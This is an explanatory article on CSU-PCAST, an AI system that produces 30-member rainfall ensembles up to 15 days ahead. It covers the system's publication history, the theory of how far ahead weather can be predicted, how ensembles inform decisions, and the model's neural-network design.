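# Colorado State University's AI system for forecasting rainfall scenarios up to two weeks ahead

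## What was announced, and why forecasters use many scenarios

CSU-PCAST, short for Colorado State University Precipitation foreCAST, is an artificial-intelligence system that forecasts rainfall worldwide for the next 15 days. Each run produces 30 scenarios for how rain may fall. Meteorologists call the set an ensemble and each scenario a member. Haonan Chen, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Colorado State University in Fort Collins, leads the group that built the system.

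Each member is a sequence of 60 maps, each showing the rain that falls in one six-hour period. The points on a map are 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude apart, about 28 kilometres at the equator. Each map has 721 rows and 1,440 columns, or just over a million points, so one run of the system produces close to 1.9 billion rainfall amounts.

A forecast's lead time is how far ahead it looks from its starting moment. CSU-PCAST reaches a lead time of 15 days, the far end of what forecasters call the medium range (roughly days 3 to 15). The system's designers chose this length. A forecasting system can produce a map for day 14 even if the map is no more accurate than an estimate based on past years' records. CSU-PCAST improves on other forecasts over a shorter range. In *CSU-PCAST*, the manuscript that describes the system, Xiong and Chen (2025) report their clearest gains over the main US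 ensemble in the first five to seven days and for light rain.

### The publication record

Reports appeared in July 2026 that Chen's team had published the work in *npj Climate and Atmospheric Science*, a journal of the Nature group. The science news site Phys.org ran a notice with the headline *Researchers develop AI-driven method to improve forecasts weeks in advance* and a single sentence, according to which the research "could improve the accuracy of precipitation forecasts up to two weeks in advance". The sentence is more tentative than the headline, which omits both the "could" and the two-week limit.

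Chris Bianchi, a television meteorologist in Colorado, is also guarded about forecasts two weeks ahead. He told The Colorado Sun that he now looks at AI models before the older physics-based ones. He expected "pretty darn good AI-driven forecasts up to two weeks out" within five years, but said he was not quite ready to say so on air.

The Phys.org notice doesn't give the name of the system or the journal, and no journal page under the name CSU-PCAST has turned up. The link between the July reports and CSU-PCAST is therefore an inference from the lead researcher, the subject and the dates. Xiong and Chen posted their manuscript in October 2025 and a heavily revised version in June 2026, a month before the reports. The revision also ends with statements on data, code, author contributions and competing interests, which Nature journals require, though many other journals do too. The match is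 very probably right, but if the journal article differs from the June 2026 revision, the article's text and numbers take precedence.

The revision also matters because the system's makers narrowed their claims about its results. The first version, from 2025, used two months of test forecasts and described an advantage at long lead times. That advantage largely disappears in the revision, which covers a full year, so results quoted from the 2025 text are out of date.

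The paper's first version had two authors, Tianyi Xiong and Haonan Chen. The revision added Mahoney, Tang, Smith and Bytheway. Chen and Tang conceived the essential ideas. Xiong trained and tested the model under Chen's supervision and wrote the original text, while Mahoney, Smith and Bytheway commented on the analysis and reviewed the article. The new affiliations include the Physical Sciences Laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's weather and ocean agency. Sergey Frolov of the same laboratory gave feedback.

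NOAA also paid for the research through a grant, and the US weather service, which is part of NOAA, runs the ensemble that Xiong and Chen use as their benchmark. The authors declare no competing interests.

The authors say they will release the trained model files on a university website, along with the programs that prepare the data and run a forecast. They offer the training programs on reasonable request. The release of the model files has not been confirmed. Until the files are available, outside groups cannot easily rerun the published forecasts or try the system on other years and storms.

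Chen had done related work before this project. Colorado State University's *NSF CAREER recipient using AI to advance weather forecasting* (2023) describes a suite of AI models, then under development, that use radar observations of clouds and rain. The university's Department of Atmospheric Science has a different AI system for rainfall with a confusingly similar name, CSU-MLP, and its results are not evidence about CSU-PCAST. Colorado State University's *Improving probabilistic forecasts of high-impact weather with the CSU-Machine Learning Probabilities system* describes CSU-MLP as part of a long collaboration with the Weather Prediction Center, a national forecasting office, on warnings of excessive rain.

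### Physics, archives and the starting point

For decades forecasters have relied on numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The method divides the air into a three-dimensional grid and assigns each cell values for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture. The computer then uses equations for fluid motion and heat flow to calculate how those values change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation thousands of times, starting each time from the latest values, until it reaches the last day of the forecast.

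Rain is hard to simulate with this method because much of it falls from clouds smaller than a grid cell, which the model can represent only through simplified formulas. Xiong and Chen cite comparisons in which physics-based models produce rain too often and too weakly, with drizzle where real weather alternates between dry hours and downpours.

The simulation also needs a starting point. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave gaps in coverage, so a forecasting centre blends their measurements with its own short forecast from a few hours earlier. The result, called an analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. The US weather service prepares an analysis four times a day for its Global Forecast System (GFS), which then computes a single physics-based forecast out to 16 days on a 13-kilometre grid.

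A reanalysis applies the same blending to the past. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, ran one modern system over decades of archived observations to produce ERA5, an hourly record of the global atmosphere with no gaps or changes of method. Developers of AI weather models widely use it for training. ERA5 is released with a delay, so it cannot be the starting point for a live forecast. CSU-PCAST was therefore trained on ERA5 but starts each forecast from the current GFS analysis.

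For the rainfall itself, Xiong and Chen used a different record, NASA's IMERG, which combines measurements from many satellites into a global estimate of rain for every half hour, at a spacing of about 10 kilometres. NASA issues it in Early, Late and Final versions. The team used the Final version, which takes longest to appear but includes the most microwave measurements and is corrected for systematic error. They consider it a better guide than ERA5 to how rain varies during the day, which matters for a system that forecasts six hours at a time.

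Each of these products enters the work at a different stage:

| Product | What it is | Its place in the CSU-PCAST work |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | European reconstruction of past weather | Training data for 57 atmospheric and surface variables, 1998 to 2018, with 2019 held back for checking |
| IMERG Final | NASA's satellite rainfall record | The rainfall that the model learns to reproduce, and later the yardstick for its forecasts |
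| GFS analysis | US estimate of the current atmosphere | Starting point of each forecast |
| GEFS | US physics-based ensemble | The forecast to beat |

An AI weather model does not use the equations. Such models learn patterns from vast archives of past weather and then produce forecasts in a fraction of the usual time, according to the Reuters report *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (Hall and Yang, 2026). In training, developers give a neural network the state of the atmosphere at a past moment, compare its output with what followed, and adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can use the current state of the atmosphere to estimate its state six hours later. It then uses that estimate to predict the next six hours, and 60 such steps produce a 15-day forecast.

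### Ensembles before AI

A weather forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The analysis is always slightly wrong, and small errors grow. Running a conventional physics model again from the same analysis doesn't show how much these errors might matter, because it gives the same forecast. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points, all compatible with the observations. They can be more confident in the forecast where the runs stay close together than where they scatter, but a single run would give a precise answer in both cases.

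CSU-PCAST gives many rainfall outcomes instead of one, as other forecasting systems have done for more than three decades. The US weather service introduced one of them, the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), in 1992.

GEFS began with a small number of members and a technique meteorologists call breeding. They ran the model from two almost identical states, measured the difference between the runs after some hours, shrank it back to its original size and added it to the next analysis. After several rounds, the fastest-growing differences dominate, and these are the errors most likely to spoil a forecast. By the mid-2000s, according to Xiong and Chen's history, GEFS had 20 altered members and one unaltered control run, with a new set every six hours. An upgrade in October 2020 brought it to 30 altered members plus the control and extended its forecasts to 35 days.

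The present GEFS uses an ensemble Kalman filter to vary the starting conditions of its forecasts. The filter runs many versions of the atmosphere in parallel and corrects each towards the latest observations. GEFS also adds randomness during the forecast, because a physics model makes errors even when its starting conditions are right. One scheme randomly strengthens or weakens the effect of processes that the model only approximates, such as cloud formation. Another restores small amounts of wind energy that the simulation tends to lose. ECMWF runs a larger ensemble, with 50 altered members and a control, out to 15 days.

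The contrast with a single forecast fits earlier AI models better than it fits forecasting practice, because many of those models gave only one forecast for each starting state. Nai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Boosting weather forecast via generative superensemble* that data-driven forecasts had matched numerical weather prediction in accuracy, with less computation, but that their "deterministic nature" left out the uncertainty in the starting state. Other groups have since built AI ensembles too, so CSU-PCAST is not the first.

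CSU-PCAST generates its scenarios in a new way. GEFS varies the starting conditions and adds random variation inside a physics model. CSU-PCAST starts all 30 scenarios from the same GFS analysis and feeds different random numbers into the neural network for each one, so each develops differently. It also learns rainfall directly from a satellite record, whereas a physics model computes rain from its approximations of clouds.

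The practical attraction of CSU-PCAST is its speed. Xiong and Chen report that a full 15-day run takes about 15 minutes on three Nvidia H100 processors, each of which produces ten scenarios, or a minute and a half of processor time per scenario. A GEFS cycle takes about three hours. The comparison somewhat favors the AI system, since GEFS production is a far larger undertaking and runs on different machines. CSU-PCAST also needs the GFS analysis before it can start, so its 15 minutes come on top of work that the weather service has already done with physics-based models.

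Scenarios that take little computing are still useful, because a centre with a fixed amount of computing can get more scenarios from a physics model only by accepting a coarser grid. A publication notice from CW3E (2026), a weather and water research centre at the University of California San Diego, presents a study, led by Nora Mascioli, of this trade-off for extreme rain over mountains. The US Army Corps of Engineers provided part of the support through its work on forecast-informed reservoir operations, in which dam operators use weather forecasts to decide when to hold water back and when to release it.

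### From 30 scenarios to one decision

Forecasters can use an ensemble to estimate how likely an event is. Suppose more than 20 mm of rain in six hours would cause flooding below a dam, and 12 of the ensemble's 30 members exceed this threshold four days from now. The raw probability of exceeding the threshold is the share of members that do so, which is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

The average of the members can hide this risk. If the 12 wet members have 30 mm each and the remaining 18 have 5 mm, the average is 15 mm, an amount that no member has. An operator who saw only the average would conclude that rainfall would stay below the threshold.

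Whether 40% is high enough to act on depends on what is at stake. Let the precaution, an early release of water, cost 10 units of money, and let the flood damage without it cost 50. Assume too that the precaution prevents all of the damage. An operator who acts pays 10 whatever the weather does. An operator who waits pays 50 if the rain comes and nothing if it stays away, so with a probability *p* of rain the average cost of waiting is 50 × *p*. Acting is the cheaper course when

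10 < 50 × *p*, which means *p* > 10/50 = 20%.

At 40%, waiting costs 20 on average and acting costs 10, so the operator should release the water. In general, an operator should act when the probability exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A second operator downstream has the same cost of 10 but only 20 to lose, so the break-even probability is 50%. That operator should wait given the same 40% forecast, which means that no single yes-or-no forecast could serve both.

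The usual frequency of the event also matters. If such rain falls in 5 of every 100 comparable periods, an operator without a forecast loses an average of 2.5 per period by never acting and spends 10 by always acting, so it is better to do nothing. An ensemble helps by identifying the few occasions when the risk rises above 20%.

Water reaches a reservoir from a whole catchment over several days, so the operator needs to consider total rainfall across many grid points and six-hour periods. Separate probabilities for each point aren't enough to calculate the chance that this total will be too high. If two neighbouring points each have a 40% chance of heavy rain, the chance that both receive it could be anything from zero to 40%, depending on whether the same storm hits both. With complete scenarios, the operator can add up the rain over the catchment within each member, then count how many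 of the 30 totals are too high. This works only to the extent that the members reproduce how real storms spread over a region. Each value also describes a grid cell tens of kilometres wide, within which one valley may receive far more rain than the average.

Thirty members also give a rather coarse estimate of probability, in steps of 3.3 percentage points. The operator in the example breaks even when six members are wet. If the true chance of rain were exactly 20% and the members were independent draws, the number of wet members would often fall anywhere from four to eight, so a count of seven is a weak reason to prefer one course to the other. A count of twelve is a much stronger reason, because a true chance of 20% would produce twelve or more only about once in a hundred forecasts.

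The calculation depends on reliable probabilities, meaning that when the ensemble gives an event a 40% chance, it should happen about 40 times in every 100. Over 100 such forecasts, an operator who always acts pays 1,000, while one who always waits pays 2,000. But if heavy rain followed only 15 times, waiting would cost 750, and acting on the forecasts would have led to needless releases.

An ensemble can err in the other direction when its members are too alike. Forecasters call such an ensemble underdispersive. Its members cover a narrower range than the forecast's actual errors, and some of the weather that occurs lies outside all of them. Suppose that 3 of 30 members show heavy rain, a raw probability of 10%, when the true chance is 30%. The operator waits, at an average cost of 15, although the release would have cost 10. Xiong and Chen find that CSU-PCAST and GEFS are both underdispersive,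 so an operator would do well to check the raw count against the system's past record, and correct it if necessary, before opening the gates.

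## Theory: how far ahead rain can be predicted

Weather forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend because the atmosphere amplifies small differences. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did much of the early work on this problem. Lorenz (1975) explained in *Climatic Predictability* that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere that obey the same physical laws eventually develop into very different weather. Observations can't show which of many similar states is the true one, so a forecaster can't tell which of the possible outcomes will occur.

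Much of the growth in forecast error comes from the way wind carries air around. If an analysis has the wind over the Pacific slightly wrong, the forecast moves warm, moist air to slightly the wrong place. That changes the pressure differences that drive the wind, so the wind error grows and the forecast misplaces the next air by even more.

### How a small error grows

Meteorologists describe this growth by its doubling time. If an error doubles every two days, it doubles seven times in 14 days and grows by a factor of

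2^(14/2) = 2^7 = 128.

A temperature error of 0.05 degrees would become 6.4 degrees, easily enough to turn snow into rain.

Growth can't continue at that rate forever. Once the forecast resembles the real weather no more closely than a random day from the same season would, the error has reached its ceiling. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, described the slowdown with the equation

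dE/dt = aE − bE²,

where *E* is the error, *a* sets how fast small errors grow and *b* sets how strongly growth slows as they get larger. While *E* is small the second term hardly matters, and the error doubles at a steady pace. Growth stops when *E* reaches *a*/*b*. With a two-day doubling time and a starting error of 1% of the ceiling, the two kinds of growth compare as follows:

| Lead time | Error with unlimited doubling | Error with levelling off |
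|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1% of ceiling | 1% of ceiling |
| 4 days | 4% | 4% |
| 8 days | 16% | 14% |
| 12 days | 64% | 39% |
| 14 days | 128% | 56% |
| 20 days | 1,024% | 91% |

Lorenz estimated the real rate of error growth from ECMWF forecasts for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. He compared forecasts issued on different days for the same date, which amount to runs of one model from slightly different starting points. He measured how much they differed in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, which is a standard guide to large-scale weather. A difference of 25 metres took about three and a half days to double. For very small errors, the equation gave a doubling time of 2.4 days, and the ceiling on errors was about 110 metres.

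Errors in small weather features grow much faster. Lorenz noted that those in thunderstorms and squall lines should double in hours or minutes. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) estimated that individual cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the very largest patterns for a few weeks. The small errors soon stop growing, but by then they have disturbed the larger flow. Lorenz wrote in 1975 that after a day or so they produce large-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days.

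Faster error growth at smaller scales limits how far better observations can extend a forecast. Each time the starting error is halved, the forecast gains less time than it did from the previous halving. If the first halving gains 24 hours, the next 12, then 6, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 48 hours, however good the observations become. If every error instead doubled in two days, regardless of scale, each halving would gain two more days.

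*The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* describes an experiment in which researchers took 12 real cases and cut the estimated error in the starting state in steps, from its present size to a thousandth of it. This added four or five days of predictability, nearly all of it from the first 90% of the reduction. If errors doubled every two days regardless of their size, the gain would have been about 20 days. The calculation assumes a nearly perfect forecast model, so it shows the gain from better starting data alone.

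### The origin of the two-week figure

Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others for a US scientific panel, though many accounts credit it to Lorenz. The panel examined how small errors grew in the global models of the time. Errors doubled in five days in the most realistic model, and from this the panel put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

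An error that doubles every five days grows only about sevenfold in two weeks, so the panel's result depended heavily on the size of the starting errors it assumed. Other estimates from the period were longer. Lorenz suggested perhaps three weeks, and Joseph Smagorinsky, who ran one of the early global models, suggested at least three. Shen and colleagues regard the two-week limit as a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s, not a law of physics.

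Later studies have revised the estimated limit but have not eliminated it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a tenfold cut in starting errors would extend midlatitude forecasts by up to five days, from about ten to about 15. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned their methods, and Zhang's co-authors responded in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites simulations fine enough to represent storm clouds, in which errors level off at about 17 days in the midlatitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. It also cites an estimate of about 23 days for ensembles, which have a longer limit because averaging their members removes some of the random error. These estimates are mostly for winds and pressure patterns, which are easier to predict than rain.

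### Why rain fails first

Pressure varies smoothly over hundreds of kilometres, so a forecast that puts a low-pressure system 50 kilometres too far east is still nearly right about the pressure at most points. But rain often comes from convection, in which warm, moist air rises in plumes a few kilometres wide and forms showers that may last less than an hour. Whether a shower forms can depend on small differences in moisture or temperature near the ground, where errors grow fastest. A large-scale forecast can correctly predict that the air will be unstable in the afternoon, while its accuracy in locating each storm is close to chance.

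Most places also get no rain most of the time, so a forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place can score worse than one that predicts no rain. Suppose 20 mm falls at one grid point and the forecast puts it at the next. The forecast is wrong by 20 mm at both points. A forecast of no rain would be wrong at only one of them, so it would have half the total error even though it missed the storm. An ensemble can spread its members over the possible positions, but it then gives a modest probability of rain over a wide area and doesn't show where the storm will hit.

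*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) directly compares forecast skill for temperature, pressure and rain, though only at long lead times. It scores forecasts of weekly weather for days 19 to 32 on a scale where zero means no better than climatology and one is perfect. In 2024, a system that combines ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with AI scored 0.16 to 0.19 for temperature, 0.08 to 0.10 for pressure and 0.03 to 0.04 for rain. ECMWF's own ensemble, after the centre's usual correction for systematic error, scored close to zero for rain over 2016 to 2024 but at least 0.06 for temperature and pressure.

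The uncorrected ECMWF ensemble reversed this order, scoring slightly above zero for rain and below zero for temperature and pressure. Its systematic errors worsened forecasts of variables that are otherwise easier to predict. A low score can therefore reflect a flawed model as well as a limit on how predictable the atmosphere is.

### Why a weekly total lasts longer

If a storm arrives on Wednesday morning instead of Tuesday evening, a forecast for each six-hour period is wrong for at least two periods, but the forecast total for the week may be exactly right. Likewise, if a storm hits the valley next to the one forecast, the total over a large region changes little.

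Averaging also makes weak patterns easier to detect. Suppose a place will get 1 mm more rain than usual in each six-hour period of the coming week, but random errors of about 4 mm hide the difference in any single period. Over the week's 28 periods, the extra rain adds up to 28 mm, while independent random errors partly cancel and total only 4 × √28, or about 21 mm. The extra rain therefore grows from a quarter of the error to about a third more than the error. The gain is smaller in real forecasts because one storm can last through several periods, so successive errors aren't independent. Adding up rain over a region helps in the same way, though errors at nearby places aren't independent either.

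The atmosphere loses the information in its starting state within roughly two to three weeks, according to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a paper on ECMWF's AI system for forecasts several weeks ahead. The ocean changes more slowly. Lorenz explained in 1975 that if different patterns of sea temperature tend to bring different weather, a forecaster can predict average weather for as long as the sea pattern is predictable. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, is the best-known example of such a pattern. Merket (2026), in *Chasing subseasonal forecasts with AI*, names it as one of the large patterns that give forecasts some skill beyond two weeks, but adds that reliable forecasts at that range have been largely out of reach.

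Dong and Mengaldo (2026) apply this idea in *S2S-JEPA*. They trained an AI model to predict only the slow components of the weather and leave out fine detail that no forecast can get right so far ahead. They report results comparable to those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and better on several measures in weeks 5 and 6.

CSU-PCAST forecasts six-hour rainfall at single grid points, which is harder than forecasting weekly regional totals. Weekly totals added up from its maps may well remain useful further ahead than the individual maps. But the system starts from atmospheric data and was trained to advance the weather six hours at a time, so success with weekly totals elsewhere doesn't show that it would do equally well.

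### Three meanings of forecast range

The range of a forecast can mean how far ahead it runs, how long it stays more accurate than another forecast, or how long it stays more accurate than climatology. CSU-PCAST runs 15 days ahead. Its advantage over GEFS is clearest in the first week and ends before day 15. Finding out how long it outperforms climatology requires a separate comparison with records of past weather.

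A skill score makes such comparisons with the formula

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the reference).

Suppose that on day 10 system A has an average error of 2.1 mm, system B 2.4 mm and climatology 2.0 mm. System A has a skill of 1 − 2.1/2.4, or about 0.13, measured against B, but 1 − 2.1/2.0, or −0.05, measured against climatology. It is more accurate than B, but both are less accurate than a forecast based on past averages. Conversely, two equally accurate systems may both beat climatology for ten days even though neither beats the other.

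### Forecasts beyond two weeks

A recent result from Vonich and Hakim challenges the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to test how far ahead a single forecast could be accurate with a better starting state. They began with the ERA5 state for a past date, ran GraphCast forward and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it and ran the forecast again. After hundreds of rounds, they had a starting state that produced a forecast much closer to the real weather.

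They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, and fitted each forecast to the following 14 days. At day 10 the average error, a weighted mean of squared errors over many variables, was 86% lower than in forecasts started from the original ERA5 state. Every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, using more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height remained useful for 27.5 days, by a common standard of skill.

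None of these were real forecasts, since the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, also pointed out that the researchers had tested it only on historical data. The 27.5-day figure also doesn't apply to rain. GraphCast produces six-hour rainfall, but it performed best on height, and it ran here on a one-degree grid, which is far too coarse for individual storms.

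It is also unclear how much the adjustments corrected the starting state and how much they offset GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Its error at day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so less than half of the improvement carried over. Pangu-Weather was at some disadvantage because it could use only one of the two adjusted states that GraphCast takes as input. Still, the result is better evidence that improved starting states could help than that the atmosphere is predictable for a month.

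The six-week forecasts reported in October and November 2026 come from a different kind of work. Winn's *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (2026) announced them for MIT, and Paul's *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (2026) presented them as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* (2026) followed in November. These reports are based on the paper by Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft and other institutions outside MIT.

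Their method learns to correct an existing ensemble's probabilities rather than simulating the weather itself. For each place, it divides past weekly values into five equally common ranges, from very dry to very wet in the case of rain, and calculates the ensemble's probability for each. One correction removes errors that the ensemble has tended to make at that place and time of year. Another blends in recent observations and climatology. The final forecast averages the two corrected forecasts.

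From September to November 2025, Guan and colleagues tested this on rain in real time in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams submit forecasts every week. Their entry came first for rain, temperature and pressure in both of the weeks scored, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. It scored 0.06 to 0.07 for rain, where a score above zero means the forecast beat climatology. The corrected forecasts of six national and international centres all scored below zero.

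A score of 0.07 means an error 7% lower than climatology's, which is a small but real improvement. Winn's statement that the forecasts beat climatology at this range for the first time is too strong, because several earlier systems already had positive scores in Guan and colleagues' results. The tests stop at day 32, well short of six weeks. The results don't conflict with Lorenz's limit of a few weeks, which applied to day-to-day weather. Half a century earlier, he had allowed for longer forecasts of averages.

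### Whether AI models reproduce the growth of errors

The theoretical limit on how far ahead rain can be predicted depends on small errors growing quickly, and AI models may not reproduce that growth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran forecasts whose starting conditions differed by smaller and smaller amounts. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but in the AI models differences of all sizes grew at the same moderate rate.

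Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast weather. To test the idea, they trained networks of the same design on different data from a simple mathematical system devised by Lorenz, which links eight slow variables to 256 fast ones. A network trained on the complete system reproduced the rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.

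Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version, in which small errors grew quickly, did so for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so more of its own errors can build up. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the cause as well as the simple system does. If the explanation is right, AI models forecast large-scale weather well partly because they learn the average effect of small-scale weather without its errors.

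Vonich and Hakim suggest that the slow error growth may be realistic, if small-scale errors have little influence on large-scale weather. Simulations of two winter storms by Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support, because errors in the large-scale flow dominated from the start. But a model that doesn't reproduce fast error growth can't show whether such growth limits real forecasts.

The question matters more for an ensemble, because its members should separate as fast as real uncertainty grows. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one, using 50 members each and a single five-day forecast from June 2021. In all four AI ensembles, differences between members spread to larger scales as theory predicts, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. At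 wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, three of them already had as much spread as ECMWF's at the first step, so there was little growth left to observe. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and AI, failed most clearly, because it started with far too little spread and didn't catch up.

Neither group tested CSU-PCAST. It learned from ERA5 in six-hour steps, so the same weakness is plausible, which would help explain why its ensemble is underdispersive. But GEFS, which computes the growth of errors from physics, is underdispersive too, so a narrow ensemble alone doesn't show that CSU-PCAST gets that growth wrong.

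## How the model makes and learns its rainfall scenarios

CSU-PCAST makes all its scenarios with a single neural network. Each pass through the network advances the forecast by six hours and produces a map of the rain that falls in that time. A 15-day scenario takes 60 passes in a row.

The design is based on FuXi, an AI weather model from Fudan University in Shanghai that also forecasts 15 days in six-hour steps (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, *FuXi*). Xiong and Chen kept its general layout and added two things: random numbers that make the 30 scenarios differ, and a separate output branch for rain.

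### One six-hour step

For a forecast that starts at midnight Greenwich time, the network receives two states of the atmosphere from GFS analyses, one for midnight and one for 6 p.m. the evening before. Together, the two states show how a storm is moving as well as where it is.

Each state consists of 57 maps. Forty-eight show six variables at each of eight pressure levels, from 850 hectopascals (about 1.5 kilometres up) to 200 (about 12 kilometres up). The six variables are temperature, humidity, the vertical motion of the air, the two horizontal components of the wind, and geopotential, which gives the height of each pressure level. The other nine maps cover temperature, dew point and wind near the ground, air pressure, soil moisture, the total water vapour overhead, and the energy available to rising air, a guide to the chance of thunderstorms. Three fixed maps of elevation, soil type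 and the boundary between land and sea bring each state to 60 maps, so two states make 120.

At full resolution these maps hold about 124 million numbers, too many for the network to relate to one another directly. It therefore divides the globe into patches of 4 by 4 grid points. Each patch is about 110 kilometres across at the equator and contains 16 points on 120 maps, or 1,920 numbers, which the network condenses into 1,536 features. Each feature is a weighted sum of the patch's numbers, with weights learned in training. One feature might track something like moist air moving north, but nobody assigns these meanings in advance.

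The result is a grid of 180 by 360 positions with 1,536 features at each. An encoder then halves the grid in both directions, to 90 by 180, so that each position covers two degrees of latitude and longitude. The network also receives the date and hour as sines and cosines, which place 31 December next to 1 January. Its calculations wrap around the left and right edges of the map, which meet on the globe.

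The features now pass through 48 processing blocks, in which positions exchange information. A decoder with two branches then turns them back into maps at the original spacing. It also uses features the encoder computed on the finer grid, which help restore detail. One branch produces the 57 weather variables for six in the morning, and the other produces the rainfall between midnight and six.

For the next step, the network takes the midnight state and its own forecast for 6 a.m., and predicts the state at noon. Each step discards the older of the two input states. The rain map goes into the finished forecast but isn't fed back into the network, because CSU-PCAST never uses rain as an input. FuXi does use it, as one of its 70 variables.

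Leaving rain out of the inputs prevents a bad rain map from damaging later steps, but it also means that the network's structure doesn't tie rain to the water in the air. A physics-based model removes water vapour from a grid cell when rain forms there. CSU-PCAST computes humidity and rain in separate branches, and the two agree only to the extent that the model learned their relationship in training. Earlier rain can still influence later rain through its effects on humidity and soil moisture.

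### Attention within windows

The 48 blocks use attention, a method that sets how much information each position takes from the others. For every position, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys of other positions, and the closer a key matches, the more weight it gives to the value from the same position as that key. This allows a patch ahead of a cold front to take in information from patches behind the front.

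CSU-PCAST measures the match by the cosine of the angle between query and key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(cos(Q, K)/τ + B) V

Here *B* adjusts the match for the relative location of the two positions, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the best matches. The model learns both during training. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so unusually large features don't produce extreme weights.

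With 16,200 positions on the grid, comparing every position with every other would take about 262 million comparisons in each block. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, found a cheaper way for images, and both FuXi and CSU-PCAST use a later version of it. The network divides the grid into square windows and compares only positions in the same window. For *N* positions with *C* features each and windows *M* positions wide, Liu and colleagues give the number of operations as

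all positions: 4*NC*² + 2*N*²*C*

windows only: 4*NC*² + 2*M*²*NC*.

Only the last term differs, growing with the square of *N* when attention covers the whole grid and in proportion to *N* when it is limited to windows. On a grid of 16,200 positions with 1,536 features, windows seven positions wide (the default for images) would make that term 330 times smaller. The total would fall only about sixfold, from 960 billion operations to 155 billion, because the network must still compute the queries, keys and values.

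Every other block shifts the windows by half their width, so that the old boundaries fall inside the new windows. Without this shift, neighbouring positions on opposite sides of a boundary could never exchange information. Over 48 blocks, information can cross many windows.

Working locally suits a six-hour step, in which a jet-stream wind of 50 metres per second carries air about 1,100 kilometres, or five positions on the coarse grid at the equator. Towards the poles, the positions are closer together from east to west, so the same wind crosses more of them.

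### How 30 scenarios arise from one starting point

If the network used no random numbers, all 30 members would be identical. The random numbers enter through a routine operation called layer normalisation. At each position, the network subtracts the average of the features and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a convenient range. It then multiplies each feature by a scale, γ, and adds a shift, β. In an ordinary network, γ and β stay fixed after training. In CSU-PCAST they depend on random noise, *z*:

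CLN(x, z) = γ(z) LN(x) + β(z)

LN(x) is the normalised feature, and CLN stands for conditional layer normalisation. For example, one member's noise might give a scale of 1.1 and a shift of 0.02, which changes a normalised feature from 0.5 to 0.57. Another's might give 0.9 and −0.03, which changes it from 0.5 to 0.42. If the feature relates to moisture over the Gulf of Mexico, the two members will treat that moisture slightly differently.

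The noise is a map of random numbers with half the resolution of the weather maps in each direction. The network cuts it into a 90 by 180 grid of patches, each 4 by 4 points, with one patch for each position in the blocks. The scale and shift therefore vary from place to place. Each block applies the scale and shift twice, once before the attention and once before the calculation that follows it. The network draws new noise for every pass.

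Raw noise is unrelated to weather, so the network has to learn how to use it. Training can strengthen the noise's effect on features that matter for uncertain weather and weaken it elsewhere. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) had already used the same kind of noise conditioning in an AI ensemble at ECMWF. Xiong and Chen's training score also comes from that system.

In the first pass, all 30 members have the same input, so their forecasts for six in the morning differ only because of the noise. In the second pass, they still share the midnight analysis, but each also has its own forecast state. From the third pass on, the only inputs they share are the geography and the time. Each member then runs to day 15 independently of the other 29.

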